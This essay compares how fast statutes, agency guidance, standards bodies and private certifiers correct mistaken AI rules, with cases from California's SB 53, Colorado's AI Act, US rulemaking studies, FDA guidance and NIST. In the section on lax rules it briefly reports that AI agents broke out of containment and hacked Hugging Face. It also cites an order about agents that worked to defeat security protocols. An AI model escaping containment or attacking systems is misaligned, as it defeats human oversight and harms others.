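# How fast state regulation and private certification of AI correct mistaken rules

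## What counts as a mistaken rule and how its correction is timed

Governments, expert committees and private firms write rules for how companies build and release artificial intelligence (AI). They base these rules on what researchers and companies know at the time, which can change within months, so every system of oversight will sometimes enforce a rule that newer evidence contradicts. The four main regimes are statutes and binding regulations, guidance from public agencies, standards agreed among industry experts, and checks by private auditors and certifiers. People usually compare them on how strictly they bind and whom they answer to. They less often compare how soon each one replaces a mistaken rule, which matters more the faster the technology changes.

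California offers an example. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, places safety and reporting duties on the developers of "frontier models". The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model) whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning (California Department of Technology, *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*). The legislature wanted this threshold to identify the models at the frontier of AI development. On 4 December 2026, fourteen months after the governor signed the law, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave evidence that the threshold misses some of them. Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer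 than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic may still be covered by the law, because a company with one model above the threshold counts as a frontier developer.

### Four regimes, sorted by instrument

What separates the regimes is the instrument, whoever issues it.

- Statutory regulation means the laws that a legislature passes, together with the binding rules that agencies make under them. SB 53 belongs here.
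- Agency guidance is a public body's published view of how to comply. It does not itself bind anyone, though a company that ignores it takes a risk.
- Standards bodies are organisations in which industry and other experts agree technical standards. Examples are ISO, which works worldwide, CEN-CENELEC in Europe, and the PCI Security Standards Council, which writes security requirements for handling payment-card data.
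- Third-party auditors and certifiers are private bodies, independent of the developer, that check it against criteria and then report or issue a certificate.

Sorting by issuer would misplace several important cases. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a government agency, but its AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026, *MARLA*). The framework does not explain how to comply with any statute, so it belongs with the standards.

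Private firms can also enforce public law. In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws that provide for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry for AI auditors who check compliance with state law. The European Union similarly uses notified bodies, which are private certifiers that member states authorise to approve regulated products. It also has harmonised standards written by private experts. Once the EU's Official Journal cites a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the law.

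The instrument that contains a rule determines who has to agree before the rule can change. An auditor can rewrite its own checklist on its own, but not the statute behind it. So when a private firm certifies compliance with a public law, a mistake may be in the checklist or in the statute, and one can take much longer to correct than the other.

The more common split between hard and soft law is less useful here because neither label indicates how long a revision takes. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, an article for the American Academy of Actuaries, defines hard law as rules that a government or legal system enforces and soft law as voluntary rules that depend on moral or reputational influence. It lists standards and guidelines under hard law, though others would call many of them soft.

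### Four ways for a rule to be wrong

A mistaken rule is one that current evidence shows to be too strict, too lax, aimed at the wrong thing, or impossible to follow. A rule may have been the best available guess when it was adopted and still count as mistaken a year later. A company's dislike of a rule is not evidence that the rule is mistaken.

SB 53 is an example of a lax rule. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state judged that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that the governor should have signed an earlier and broader bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. If Wiener is right, SB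 53 was already too lax before the hack made this public.

A rule can also measure the wrong thing, and the 10²⁶-operation threshold probably does. It uses computing power as a proxy for capability. As developers learn to get more capability out of each operation, strong models fall below the threshold, while a wasteful developer's mediocre model may exceed it. Changing the number would not fix this. If the only problem were that cheaper training had pushed harmless models over the threshold, the rule would merely be too strict, and raising the number would be enough. The EU AI Act's compute threshold is vulnerable to both problems.

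People tend to discover that a rule is impossible to follow when someone first tries to comply. Buscemi and colleagues describe how testing under the AI Act can reveal requirements for which no adequate assessment method exists. They add that experts have not agreed what score on properties such as bias, robustness and explainability would count as compliance in a given context. An engineer who has to prove that a system is robust can therefore run a benchmark, but nobody can tell her whether the result satisfies the law.

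How quickly anyone notices a mistaken rule depends on the kind of error. Companies covered by an over-strict rule have reason to complain at once, and they can usually document what it costs them. A lax rule suits the companies it covers, so evidence against it may not appear until an incident. Evidence that a rule targets the wrong thing is often held inside the companies too. For example, outsiders could only estimate how much computing power Anthropic had used until Kaplan wrote about it. It is therefore risky to call a regime fast when all its quick corrections favoured industry.

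### Detection, revision and uptake

The correction lag is the time from the first public evidence that a rule is wrong to the day the people and companies under the rule follow its replacement. It has three parts: detection, which ends when the rule-maker accepts the evidence; revision, which ends when the text changes; and uptake, which ends when those people and companies change what they do.

The correction of SB 53's reporting rule is so far only partly complete. Pho's article appeared on 9 September 2026, some time after the hack. On 18 September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked to defeat security protocols, and the governor convened a group of experts to recommend changes to the law. Two months later, the Governor of California announced the recommendations in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting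 even stronger* (2026). They include wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a state power to order an emergency shutdown. Ten weeks from a critical news story to an official proposal is quick. But the governor cannot amend the statute without a new bill, and companies must then build whatever that bill requires.

The drafters of SB 53 did plan for some errors. When he signed it on 29 September 2025, the Governor of California (2025) announced that the Department of Technology would recommend updates every year. The department's first report on the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027. The process is slowed because the department can only recommend changes to definitions, which the legislature must then pass, and because it closed its public consultation on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. The department's brief covers "recent evidence", so its staff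 may still consider the article, but it came too late for anyone to raise its point through the public form in the first round.

Detecting a mistaken rule often requires several parties to act in sequence. Buscemi and colleagues divide the process under the AI Act into stages: someone translates a legal duty into a test, runs the test, reports the result and pools it with other results. Only then can a public body adapt the guidance, the standard or the law. The evidence must also pass from the company to a national authority and then to the EU. Buscemi and colleagues see a particular weakness at the start, where engineers are not trained to read the legal duties and lawyers cannot evaluate the evidence that engineers produce. Their model rests on two pilot cases and does not time the stages, so it shows where delays can arise but not how long they last.

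One discouraging precedent comes from finance, where regulators have run "sandboxes" (schemes in which firms try out products under supervision) for about a decade. A 2025 review by Allen found little evidence that the benefits to participating firms had improved the wider regulatory system. The AI Act also relies on sandboxes, and the EU has moved the deadline for each member state to open one from 2026 to August 2027.

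### Why publication dates mislead

The dates on a regime's documents can be a misleading measure of how fast it corrects mistaken rules. Mistakes in a standard with a new edition every year may last longer than a reader would expect from the dates, and mistakes in a statute that legislators amend once a decade may be corrected sooner.

The time between two editions of a standard does not show how quickly errors are corrected, because a committee may publish on schedule for five years and keep the same bad clause in each edition. Correction time has to be counted from the date when evidence against the clause became public. Choosing that date takes judgement, since early evidence is often thin and contested. Counting from public evidence also leaves out private knowledge, such as what Anthropic's staff knew about how much computing power they were using well before December 2026. This makes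 every regime look faster than it is, especially one whose rule-makers learn things from companies in confidence.

A corrected rule has no effect until people follow it. Rule-makers often allow a transition period, and a private certificate may stay valid under the old criteria until its next renewal, so publication dates can make correction look faster than it was. They can also make it look slower when practice changes before the text does, for example when an agency stops enforcing a requirement that everyone knows is obsolete, or when auditors start to accept a sensible substitute.

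### The share of time under a wrong rule

The harm from slow correction depends on how often evidence overturns a regime's rules as well as on how long each correction takes, and simple arithmetic can combine the two. A two-year lag, for example, would hardly matter for a rule that goes wrong once a century.

Suppose that after each correction a rule stays right for an average of 1/r years, until new evidence overturns it. The wrong rule then stays in force for L years, where L is the correction lag. Each cycle lasts 1/r + L years, so the share of time under a wrong rule is L / (1/r + L), or rL / (1 + rL).

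The table applies this to three lags, which are illustrations and not measurements.

| Correction lag (L) | Overturned after 5 years on average (r = 0.2) | After 1 year (r = 1) | After 6 months (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 58% | 88% | 93% |
| 0.7 years | 12% | 41% | 58% |
| 0.25 years | 5% | 20% | 33% |

With r = 1, the rule is wrong about 88% of the time if the lag is seven years, and still 20% of the time if it is three months. Modest improvements to a very slow regime help little, since even halving the seven-year lag only lowers the figure from 88% to 78%. The gains are larger once the lag is shorter than the time a correct rule lasts.

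A rule that takes seven years to correct but holds good for five scores 58%, the same as one that takes about eight months to correct and holds good for six months. This is the best argument for slow regimes. A statute that states a broad duty, such as a duty to manage serious risks, may hold good through changes in technology that would make a detailed test procedure mistaken. Comparing the regimes at a single value of r assumes that their rules hold good equally long.

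The formula also assumes that every replacement is correct, though revisions can themselves be wrong, and it gives trivial and dangerous errors equal weight. It further assumes that no new evidence arrives during a correction, which is doubtful when the correction takes seven years. If overturning evidence instead arrives at random, at a steady rate r, and each revision addresses only the evidence that prompted it, the share becomes 1 − e^(−rL). For r = 1, the three figures are 99.9%, 50% and 22%, so the slow regime comes out worse and the order stays the same.

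### The pacing problem

Most writing on the speed of regulation concerns the "pacing problem". Margan uses the term for cases where technology outruns the rules by an inordinate and unreasonable margin. He argues that some delay is deliberate and healthy, because a technology may fizzle out and rules written too early tend to be too strict or too lenient. This caution rests on what he calls the golden principle of traditional rule-making, that a published rule should never need to change. He also cites the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easy to control before its effects are known but hard to control afterward.

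The pacing problem concerns the time between a technology's arrival and a rule for it, whereas the correction lag starts with a rule already in force. A government could legislate early and still be slow to correct mistakes because it never reviews the law.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes an "evidence dilemma" in deciding when to act: a premature response may entrench ineffective policies, and a late one leaves society exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law obliges companies to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. How much this helps depends on the correction lag. Entrenchment is a strong reason to wait if a bad rule will last seven years and a weak one if it will last three months. In the formula, waiting for a technology to mature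 lowers r and quick revision lowers L, so a government that cannot do one has more reason to do the other. With AI, waiting may not lower r by much, since the technology shows little sign of stabilizing.

Few studies measure all four regimes on the same scale. Studies of the pacing problem tend to time a single law or compare countries by the date of their first binding rule. The record of how particular rules were corrected is mostly in official notices and standards bodies' change logs. The people who wrote these had little reason to note when evidence of a mistake first appeared or when companies changed what they did.

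## The case for statutes and binding regulations

Statutes have a reputation for changing slowly, so people who want the law to govern AI have to explain how it would keep up with the evidence. They argue that only a binding rule changes what an unwilling company does, that legislatures act fast once a mistake is public, and that a law can include procedures for correcting itself.

### Binding the unwilling

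*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes a scheme in which developers would need government approval to train or release advanced AI models. Its precedents include the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors. Such a scheme has to be compulsory because the developer most likely to release a dangerous model is also the least likely to submit to a check voluntarily.

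Making rules binding mainly shortens the time companies take to adopt a corrected rule. When a legislature or agency changes a binding rule, the new version applies to every covered company from the same date, including those that preferred the old one, whereas an improved voluntary guideline affects only the companies that choose to follow it.

Binding rules also give companies something they can rely on. In 2026 Colorado's attorney general responded to complaints about the tight deadline for new AI rules by promising to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that such a promise does not bind future enforcement decisions, and he wanted the leniency written into the rule.

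A law can require companies to provide evidence as well as follow rules, which helps regulators detect mistakes in those rules. US mine inspectors visit every mine at least twice a year. Mine safety officials told the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that what the inspectors learn helps them write standards (*Workplace Safety and Health*, 2012).

Binding rules also keep mistakes in force. Even if an engineer sees that a legally required test measures the wrong thing, her company has to run it until someone changes the law.

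### Speed after a disaster

In 1968 an explosion at the Farmington coal mine killed 78 miners. The next year Congress passed a mine safety act that directed the Secretary of the Interior to write and revise safety standards. The Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year. In the three years after the act, it proposed 44 (Yackee and Yackee, 2012, *Testing the Ossification Thesis*).

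Mark and Scher see the same pattern elsewhere. Congress created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, and it passed the Dodd-Frank financial regulation act after the 2008 crash had already pushed unemployment to 10%. They conclude that with dangerous AI, a government that waits for a catastrophe may have no chance to react.

In all these cases the old rules were too lax, and serious harm had made that obvious. The cases are poor evidence that legislatures quickly fix rules that are too strict or that measure the wrong thing, since those errors rarely make the news. A new statute may also be only the start of the work, as with Dodd-Frank, which left regulators with hundreds of rules to write.

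### Devices that correct a law from within

A review clause requires someone to re-examine a rule at set intervals, even if nobody has noticed an error. The Clean Air Act, for example, requires the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to review its standards for certain pollutants regularly, and EPA officials told GAO that this made setting standards easier. The Occupational Safety and Health Act has no such requirement. Some of the experts GAO interviewed wanted Congress to let the workplace safety agency, OSHA, update a group of outdated health standards at once, because existing law requires it to analyse each hazard separately.

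A review does not change a rule by itself. The annual review of SB 53, for example, only produces recommendations. A review is also of little use without data on how the rule performs, so GAO (2007) recommended that, while writing certain new rules, agencies consider how and when they would measure the results.

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, so supporters have to win a vote to keep the rule, whereas normally critics have to win one to remove it. This suits rules that may turn out to be too strict. It doesn't help correct a rule that is too lax, and a good rule can lapse because the legislature was too busy to renew it. Legislators can attach a sunset to a single provision. For example, Colorado's new AI law gives companies 60 days to fix most violations before the state can act, and that grace period ends in 2030, according to a Taiwanese news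 report, 葉 (2026), *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*.

A legislature can set a duty in law and delegate the details to an agency, which can change them whenever it decides to. In the EU, the European Commission can amend specified parts of a law through a delegated act, without a new legislative procedure, though the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block it. The Commission can change the computing-power threshold in the EU AI Act this way, whereas California would need a new bill to change its own.

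Emergency rules take effect before they face scrutiny, but the agency must first find an urgent danger, which is hard to prove. As of a 2012 GAO report, OSHA had not issued an emergency temporary standard since 1983 because it found the required evidence too hard to assemble. In November 2021 OSHA issued one requiring vaccination or testing for Covid-19 at large employers, and the Supreme Court blocked it within ten weeks.

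OSHA has found a broad duty more useful. Its founding act requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards, whether or not a specific standard exists. After holiday shoppers crushed a store worker to death, OSHA used this duty to cite the employer in 2009 without first having to write a rule about crowds. A similar duty on AI developers would have covered some of the incidents that SB 53's reporting threshold missed, but developers would have known less in advance about what it required of them.

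### Where a rule change loses time

Only another statute can amend a statute. A legislator has to sponsor a bill, committees have to consider it, both chambers have to pass the same text, and the governor or president has to sign it. The amendment then needs a start date that gives companies time to prepare. A determined majority can do all this in days. It usually takes longer because legislators have to wait for the next session and because people who agree that a law is wrong often disagree about what should replace it.

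US agencies can change their own rules without going back to Congress, through a procedure called notice and comment. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2009) describes it in three phases.

1. The agency decides that it needs a rule. Staff gather information and write a concept document, and managers approve it. Nothing limits how long this takes, and officials told GAO that it is sometimes a major part of the whole process.
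2. Staff draft the rule and analyse its effects, including the paperwork it creates and the burden on small firms. For the most expensive rules they also weigh costs against benefits. If the rule is significant, a White House office called OIRA reviews the draft, generally within 90 days. The agency then publishes the proposal.
3. The public comments. The agency answers the comments, revises the rule and its analysis where necessary, sends significant rules back to OIRA, and publishes the final text with a start date.

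Opponents can then sue. To amend or repeal the rule later, an agency normally goes through all three phases again, although GAO notes that agencies may skip the proposal in certain circumstances.

GAO picked 16 significant rules at random from four agencies. They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly fourteen. A safety rule for sightseeing flights took 1.75 years to be proposed and another 3.33 to become final, while rules for human space flight took under two years in all. OIRA reviewed twelve of the 16, and ten of those changed as a result. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) points out that OIRA may also add delay outside its formal review, because it may intervene informally beforehand and agencies may spend time preparing for its objections.

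### Have the agencies ossified?

Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, brought the word "ossification" into this debate at a Duke law school symposium in 1990. McGarity (1992) gave the idea its standard form in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*. He argued that since the mid-1970s Congress, the White House and above all the courts had made rulemaking so burdensome that agencies delayed rules, abandoned them, or looked for ways to avoid the procedure.

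McGarity mostly blamed hard look review, under which courts began to require an agency to explain a rule in detail, consider the alternatives, and strongly justify any departure from its earlier position. The last requirement directly burdens attempts to correct a rule. In the leading Supreme Court case, *State Farm* (1983), the auto safety agency lost because it had not adequately justified dropping an existing rule on airbags and automatic seat belts.

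An agency has good reason to leave a mistaken rule alone if it expects that revising it would take years of work and carry a fair chance of losing in court. The auto safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over a recall, and it moved from writing rules to ordering recalls. If McGarity is right, an agency with a bad AI rule would probably leave it in place and work around it with guidance or lenient enforcement.

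Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Department of the Interior, whose agencies run national parks and public lands and protect endangered species. They collected 2,718 final rules from 1950 to 1990 and compared those proposed up to 1975 with those proposed later. Output rose by more than half, and agencies finished 89% of their proposals in the early period and 88% in the later one. The share of rules that were final within a year of the proposal fell from about 90% to 65%, but only 17 rules took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee also point out that the extra time may have had a benefit, since the average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, and much of the added text answered public comments.

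Yackee and Yackee's earlier study, *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), covered every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006 and also found little sign of ossification. Procedural constraints seemed to speed rules up at first, though this effect may fade or reverse as a proposal ages. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an older study of 150 EPA rules, which found almost no link between White House review and how long a rule took.

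Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the Interior study measures the wrong period and looks at the wrong rules. It counts time from when the agency publishes a proposal, although most of the work may come earlier. He cites a study by Wagner, Barnes and Peters of 90 EPA rules, which took an average of four years before the proposal and 1.5 years after it. He also says that ossification only ever affected controversial, high-stakes rules, of which the government issues about a hundred a year, and that the routine rules in Interior's figures hide delays in these rules.

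The second objection is stronger. Pierce uses the EPA ratio to suggest that most of the Interior rules actually took six to eight years, but the 90 EPA rules were emission standards for toxic air pollutants, and he says most rulemaking is very different. He also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large sample of high-stakes rules.

The consumer group Public Citizen, which campaigns for stronger regulation, used the government's regulatory agenda in *Unsafe Delays* (2016) to time "economically significant" rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. According to its release *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), rules finished in 2015 took an average of 3.4 years and those finished in the first part of 2016 took 3.8, compared with 2.4 across the whole data set. Averages by year of completion can mislead, because a year in which agencies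 finish their oldest projects will look slow.

| Source | Rules | What the clock covers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yackee and Yackee | 2,718 Interior rules, 1950–1990 | Proposal to final rule | Up to 1975: 90% within a year. Later: 90% within about two years |
| Wagner and colleagues, cited by Pierce | 90 EPA air toxics rules | Start of work to final rule | 5.5 years on average |
| GAO (2009) | 16 significant rules, four agencies | Start of work to final rule | About 4 years on average; range 1 to 14 |
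| GAO (2012) | OSHA standards, 1981–2010 | Development to issue | Over 7 years on average; range 15 months to 19 years |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules, 1996–2016 | Whole rulemaking, from agenda records | 2.4 years on average; about 12 at OSHA |

The figures mostly agree once the rules are sorted by how contested they are. Routine rules become final within a year or two of being proposed, and contested ones take about two to seven years in total. Most important AI rules would be contested, but a narrow correction that nobody opposes, such as a revised threshold, might well go through as routine.

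All of these studies mix new rules with revisions, and none measures how long detection or uptake takes. They also miss the cases that would best support McGarity's argument, in which an agency knew a rule was wrong and never tried to change it. Yackee and Yackee acknowledge that they cannot test for proposals that agencies decided not to make.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 (SB 24-205) was the first comprehensive state law on AI. It covered "high-risk" systems, which make, or are a substantial factor in making, consequential decisions about people in areas such as hiring and education. Companies that built or used these systems had to assess their impact and run programmes to manage the risk of discrimination.

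Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's AI Act "with reservations" on 17 May 2024. He warned legislators in a letter that the Act imposed complex compliance requirements, could add to a patchwork of state laws that hampered innovation, and needed refinement before it took effect (Ropes & Gray, *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care*, 2026). Critics also complained about its broad scope and about uncertainty over how to comply, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

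So at least the governor's office saw the problems immediately, but revising the law took two years. Polis asked the legislature to revisit it in the 2025 session, before its planned start date of 1 February 2026, but legislators could not agree on changes. In a special session that summer, they agreed only to delay the start to 30 June 2026. A working group of lawmakers, officials and others then tried to break the deadlock, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) describes. Meanwhile Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the Act in federal court, and the Trump administration was pressing to override state AI laws. On 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the Act was due to start, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it.

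Colorado's new law is narrower than the old one. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions, and it drops the impact assessments and risk-management programmes. The old law made developers and users jointly liable, but each is now liable only for its own share of the fault, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. People who receive an adverse decision can still get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for a human to review the decision. The new law also requires the attorney general to write detailed rules, which the old law had left optional.

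The correction lag, from the governor's letter to the new law's start date of 1 January 2027, is a little over two and a half years. If new evidence overturned a rule once a year on average, a lag that long would leave the wrong rule in force about 72% of the time. But no company ever had to comply with Colorado's old law, because the legislature postponed it when it could not agree on a better one. Postponement is the easiest correction for a legislature to make, but it only works before a law takes effect. Companies may have already spent money preparing by then, and people go without protection if the law was right after all.

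Colorado's legislature may have removed a mistaken rule, or it may have removed a sound one under pressure. The record does not show which. Because Colorado's Act never applied, nobody knows what its impact assessments would have cost or how much discrimination they would have caught. The objections to it were forecasts, many of them from companies it would have covered. The same doubt applies to the EU's Digital Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties in July 2026.

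The replacement is already being revised. The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026 and a revised draft on 6 October, and Crenshaw acknowledged that the revision met some of the Chamber's objections. At a hearing on 26 October, business groups asked for more time. The Chamber wanted the duties to start at least twelve months after the final rules, but the attorney general had kept the January date. As of 20 November, the new law was still due to start on time, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Enforcement may start later because of a court stay that the legal news site LawFuel described in June. Under the stay, the state cannot enforce either law until two weeks after a judge rules on xAI's request for an injunction, and xAI does not have to file that request until the rules are final.

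## The case for agency guidance

Colorado's legislature needed two years to rewrite a law that its governor had doubted from the start. An agency can rewrite its own guidance without asking the legislature. Supporters of guidance therefore propose that the law set a broad duty that should stay suitable for years, and that an agency keep the details up to date.

Zuiderveen Borgesius, a Dutch law professor, wrote *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2018) for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation. Statutes and treaties can take years or even decades to adopt, so he wants those that cover AI to state principles that do not depend on a particular technology. Such principles are hard to apply, so he would have regulators explain them in guidelines. The guidelines can be specific because regulators can amend them faster than statutes or treaties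 can be amended.

Zuiderveen Borgesius's main example is European data protection law. The law has no specific rules for security cameras or employee monitoring, but it applies to both when they involve personal data, and data protection authorities publish guidelines on each. By 2018 the EU's joint body of these authorities and its predecessor had adopted more than 250 guidelines. He does not call this a model to copy, and he says that bodies that write guidelines need democratic legitimacy and outside checks.

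Agency guidance also answers the complaint that broad duties such as OSHA's leave companies unsure what to do. Evidence that the guidance is wrong seldom gives a reason to change the duty itself, and the agency can revise the guidance soon afterwards.

### Why guidance is quicker to change

In the US, most binding rules must go through notice and comment. Guidance is exempt because it generally creates no legally enforceable rights or responsibilities, according to the *Draft Report and Plan on Best Practices for Guidance* from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, medical devices and most food.

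Congress put some of the procedure back for the FDA, whose guidance now comes in two levels. Level 1 covers first interpretations of a law, changes of policy that are more than minor, complex science and highly controversial subjects. It normally goes through these steps:

1. Staff write a draft, post it online and announce it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
2. The public comments, usually for 60 days.
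3. Staff consider the comments, write the final version and announce that too.

The FDA has to answer each comment on a binding rule, but not on guidance. Level 2 guidance, which covers existing practices and minor changes of policy, takes effect on publication, and the public can comment afterwards. The FDA can also put Level 1 guidance into effect before hearing any comments if it decides that consulting first is "not feasible or appropriate".

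So the agency can correct a small error at once, but reversing its position on a contested question requires the longer process unless it uses the exception. It used the exception heavily during the Covid-19 pandemic. In March 2020 it announced that it would issue its Covid guidance for immediate implementation, and it then published 84 such documents, not counting revisions.

The Paperwork Reduction Act also normally delays guidance that asks companies for information. It requires a 60-day notice, a 30-day notice and a review by the White House budget office, which together take six to nine months by most agencies' estimates. During the pandemic, the health secretary waived these requirements for voluntary requests related to Covid, and the FDA relied on the waiver for about 21 of the 84 documents. Without a waiver, an agency whose guidance asked AI developers for test results or incident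 reports could easily spend longer on this process than on drafting.

Some FDA officials have doubted that guidance is quicker than rulemaking. For *Perception and Process at the Food and Drug Administration*, Seiguer and Smith (2005) interviewed eight officials and twelve representatives of the drug, biotechnology and food industries. Officials agreed that rules were laborious, and one called writing a rule "a huge ordeal". But several complained that guidance had gathered so many layers of review that it was coming to resemble rulemaking, and one said that in practice it could take as long.

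Seiguer and Smith did not measure how long either took, and could not have learned it from the FDA's tracking system. Staff were supposed to enter a rule when they decided to write it, but usually waited until they published the proposal. One official suspected that staff did this to hide how long the work took. This supports Pierce's objection to studies that time rulemaking from the proposal.

### Guidance that companies may ignore

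Because guidance does not bind, a company can carry on as before after the agency corrects it.

Most of the industry representatives Seiguer and Smith interviewed said that companies follow FDA guidance as if it were law. Companies want to know what the agency expects of them and their competitors, and they are reluctant to depart from its current thinking. FDA staff may depart from guidance only with a good reason and a supervisor's agreement, so a company that follows it can predict how staff will treat its application.

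This reply depends on the FDA's power over companies, which cannot sell many drugs and devices without its approval. One interviewee said that the parts of the agency that review products before sale rely on guidance, while food regulation, which mostly acts after sale, needs enforceable rules. Companies release most AI models without anyone's approval, so AI guidance is closer to the food case. It will probably work on companies that fear a lawsuit or want a government contract, and have less effect on others.

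Mistakes in non-binding guidance are easier to work around than mistakes in binding rules, because a company may use another method that satisfies the law. If a recommended test measures the wrong thing, an engineer can propose a better one without waiting for the agency to revise the guidance. One industry representative cited the US criteria for exempting simple medical tests from most laboratory requirements. Health agencies proposed the criteria as a binding rule in 1995 but never finished it, and he said that by the early 2000s almost no new product would have met them. He thought guidance would have been easier to change and would have let companies justify alternatives. His industry wanted more exemptions, but the ability to use alternatives also helps when a rule is too lax.

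It is hard to claim that agency guidance both spreads corrections quickly and limits the damage from mistakes. Companies that treat guidance as law adopt its corrections quickly but also follow its mistakes, while freedom to depart from it limits the damage from mistakes but also the spread of corrections.

### Drafts that never become final

Several people told Seiguer and Smith that FDA drafts could stay unfinished for years while companies followed them as if they were final. A company that spots an error in a draft can submit a comment, but the agency has no deadline for acting on it, and some interviewees thought comments rarely changed anything.

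Binding rules have the same problem. In 1992 GAO looked at 301 proposed FDA rules and found that 72% had been pending for more than five years. But companies pay less attention to a proposed rule because they expect the final version to come with a start date.

An unfinished draft shortens the correction lag if it fixes an error in the older text, because companies that follow the draft adopt the correction early. If the draft itself is wrong, companies that follow it act on an error the agency never formally adopted, and nobody is under pressure to correct it. An expiry date on every draft would help, since the agency would have to finish or withdraw the text.

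### What one government publishes, the next can withdraw

An agency can revise guidance within weeks when the evidence changes, but a new administration can also have it withdrawn within days. Binding rules have some protection against this, and guidance has much less. The auto safety agency dropped its airbag rule in 1981, within a year of Ronald Reagan taking office, and lost in *State Farm*. McGarity blamed the duty to justify a change for slowing corrections, but that duty also stopped a new government from discarding its predecessor's rule without good reasons.

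Politics can undo statutes too, as it did in Colorado, and voters who elect a new government may want its predecessor's policies gone. For correcting mistakes, it matters whether the changes follow the evidence. US federal policy on AI has changed often enough since 2023 to check whether they do.

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It directed agencies to write a large body of guidance and required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the figure California later adopted. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, along with dozens of Biden's other orders. The change of government prompted the repeal, which the Republican Party had promised in its platform six months earlier. Critics had argued that the order would burden developers, but a first-day repeal left no time to review how its requirements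 had worked, and many of them were less than a year old. The repeal happened to remove a threshold that Kaplan's evidence later called into question.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, took its guidance on AI in hiring off its website within days, before the end of January 2025. One document, from May 2023, had explained how a long-standing test for discriminatory effects applied to hiring software, and no new evidence had shown that the explanation was wrong. The underlying law did not change, so employers were still liable if their software discriminated, but they no longer had the agency's explanation of how to check.

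The White House budget office did replace the guidance it withdrew. A second Trump order, on 23 January 2025, gave the office 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, and it published new ones on 3 April. The new government prompted this change too, but the new memoranda kept much of the old ones, including chief AI officers in each agency and a duty to test high-impact systems before use, which suggests that officials thought those parts worked. The revision took ten weeks, whereas contested binding rules take years, although these memoranda instruct the government's own agencies and not companies.

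### NIST's framework under two presidents

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework belongs with the standards, but a government agency writes it and can change it without notice and comment, so it is open to the same pressure. NIST published version 1.0 in January 2023 and promised to update it as the technology and users' experience developed. According to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page, the agency added a profile on generative AI in July 2024. ChatGPT had come out only two months before version 1.0, so NIST had plenty of new evidence to respond to. The urgency came from Biden's order, which set a deadline of 270 days that NIST met to the day.

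The next change came from a new government rather than from errors that users had found. In July 2025 the White House told NIST in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to a notice attached to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In August 2026, thirteen months later, NIST still described the revision as in progress. Deleting a few references should not take that long, so NIST is probably changing more than that. Meanwhile, organisations that use the framework don't know how much of it will change.

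A president can change agency guidance more easily than statutes, which take an act of Congress to amend. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, explains that the order covers future websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory texts. Existing statutes, regulations and guidance keep the old term until they are amended, and the new term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI.

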